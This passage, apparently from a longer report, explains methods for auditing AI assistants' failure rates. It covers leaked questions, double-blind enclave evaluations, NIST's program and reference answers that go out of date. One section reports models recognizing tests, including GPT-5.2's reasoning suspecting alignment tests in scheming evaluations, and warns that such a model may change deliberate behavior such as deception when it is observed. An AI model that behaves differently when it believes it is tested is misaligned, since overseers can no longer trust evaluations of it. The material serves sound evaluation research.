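The developer can be wrong by a factor of 21 even with its own model and logs, so an outside tester should not assume that API results apply to the app. The simplest solution is to test the app itself, though this is slow. A tester who has time for only a few hundred questions in the app can put the same ones through the API and compare the two grades for each question. If many of the pairs differ, the API results cannot be used in place of app results.

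Memory is harder to control for. A new account with memory switched off makes the test repeatable, but the result applies only to people who use the assistant that way. To cover other users, the tester would need accounts with realistic histories or volunteers willing to ask the questions from their own accounts.

Assistants that act on the world raise another difficulty, because a replay must not send real emails or delete real files. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses and tested this on OpenAI employees' coding sessions. They then asked another model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the simulating model had no extra information, the judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model could consult the original conversation,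 a copy of the code, records of past tool use and read-only network services, but few outsiders could obtain all of these.

The product can also change during the audit. In the OpenAI study, the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the hidden instructions may have caused some of this variation. Suppose an assistant fails on 2% of questions in the first two weeks of a four-week audit and on 6% in the last two. The audit will report a failure rate of about 4%, which is not the rate in either period.

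Testers can limit this problem by collecting all the answers within a day or two. If that is impossible, they should ask the questions in random order, so that each day's questions are a random sample of the full set. A statistical alarm for updates can then detect a change in the failure rate. If testers instead ask all the routine questions first and the high-stakes ones later, an update halfway through will look like a difference between the two groups of questions.

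### Leaked questions

A test can also give a falsely low failure rate because the model has learned the answers. If 30% of the questions have leaked into a model's training data and it answers them all correctly, a true failure rate of 10% will look like 7%. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the evidence that this happens. A 2024 study by Xu and colleagues found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. In 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that leaked questions inflate scores more when there are more of them and when the model is larger.

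Test questions can leak even if they are kept off the web, because anyone who tests a commercial model through its API sends them to the company in readable form. The company can promise not to store them, but the tester has to trust that nobody breaks the promise, even by accident. The company could instead give the tester the model, but it will rarely do this because the model is so valuable.

Google DeepMind's pilot of "double-blind" evaluation, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced in August, is meant to avoid both risks. It uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company operating the machine cannot read it. An evaluation works like this:

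1. One party starts the enclave. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software on it, and both parties check that it matches the software they agreed to.
2. The developer uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions.
3. Each party reviews the code that the other wants to run. It may contain hidden sections, provided that these use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
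4. When both have agreed, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that is now well behind the best. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, used safety prompts that the consortium MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had processed. AVERI's staff graded the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own prompts about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the nonprofit's software for the pilot and reports that neither evaluator could see the model, and that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

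The pilot's protection was less complete than the design intends. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran, because some of Google's code was proprietary and rewriting it would have taken too much work. The fingerprint check also relied on Google's own services. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire, but in this pilot the cloud company also owned the model. The extra computation is under 5%, and Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

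Within those limits, the method protects against leaks, so the evaluators can reuse the secret questions next year, and a low failure rate is unlikely to come from memorized answers. But the method does not ensure that the questions resemble real use or that the grades are right. The enclave also contained a model rather than the Gemini app, so the result would not cover errors caused by web search or the app's own instructions.

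NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program takes a simpler approach in which both sides trust a neutral third party. Organizations give NIST test data that nobody else can access, developers voluntarily submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with a measure of uncertainty. The program began in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). The tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics, and events in videos. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program will initially focus on models that handle both images and text.

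It therefore cannot yet provide a failure rate for an assistant that answers everyday questions, though NIST plans to add language tasks. NIST's *FAQs* also warn users not to expect similar results on new data or tasks.

Even when the questions are secret, a developer can submit many versions of a model and publicize the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study reporting that one company tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before publishing the top scorer. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point, the best score will be about two points too high by luck alone. The organizer can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or publishing every result.

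### Models that recognize a test

A model that has never seen a question may still recognize it as part of a test and behave differently. To measure this, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's conversations to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each was a test or real use.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% |
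| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Six groups of conventional tests | 98.9–100% |

The copies mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations they misclassified came from users trying out the model or doing school assignments.

A model that can recognize a test when asked does not necessarily think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained explicit suspicion that it was in a test of its alignment in 26.8% of tests for scheming, 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks, 0.018% of real conversations, and no tests of mathematics and programming ability.

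Newer models show the same problem. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reports more signs of it in that model. A September update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered together with the findings on awareness.

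These figures don't show how much a model's failure rate changes when it recognizes a test. The risk of misleading results is greatest for behavior that a model can choose, such as whether to deceive a user or help with a harmful request. An assistant with an outdated timetable will give the wrong closing time whether or not it suspects a test, unless suspecting one leads it to check another source. For factual questions, test awareness is therefore probably a smaller problem than an unrepresentative sample.

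Replaying real conversations from logs is the best available remedy for both problems. As the table shows, replayed conversations looked no more like tests than real ones did. Testers without access to logs can at least remove the obvious signs of a test by writing questions as users would, without a fixed answer format, and by leaving out instructions that only an examiner would give.

### Reference answers that go out of date

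An auditor needs correct answers to compare with the assistant's, and these can go out of date. Arizona's new deadline for confirming a ballot signature, which most of the assistants in the voting study got wrong, would also have made an old answer key wrong. Suppose an assistant fails on 2.8% of questions and 2% of the reference answers are out of date. The judge will reject nearly all of the assistant's correct answers to the questions with outdated reference answers, and the measured failure rate will be about 4.7%. If the assistant relies on the same outdated source as the answer key, the judge will instead pass its wrong answers.

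Each reference answer should have a date, a source, and a named person or office responsible for keeping it correct. For a bank's assistant, that might be the department that sets the fees. The judge should grade each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, not the day of grading. If the bank raised a $10 fee on November 15, the answer "$10" would be right on November 14 and wrong on November 16.

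Before the test, the owner also settles questions that the source leaves open or that experts disagree on, and publishes those decisions with the result. Anyone who repeats the audit the following year should first recheck every reference answer. At ten minutes each, rechecking 600 answers takes about 100 hours and costs about $6,000 at the same hourly rate, as much as the grading.
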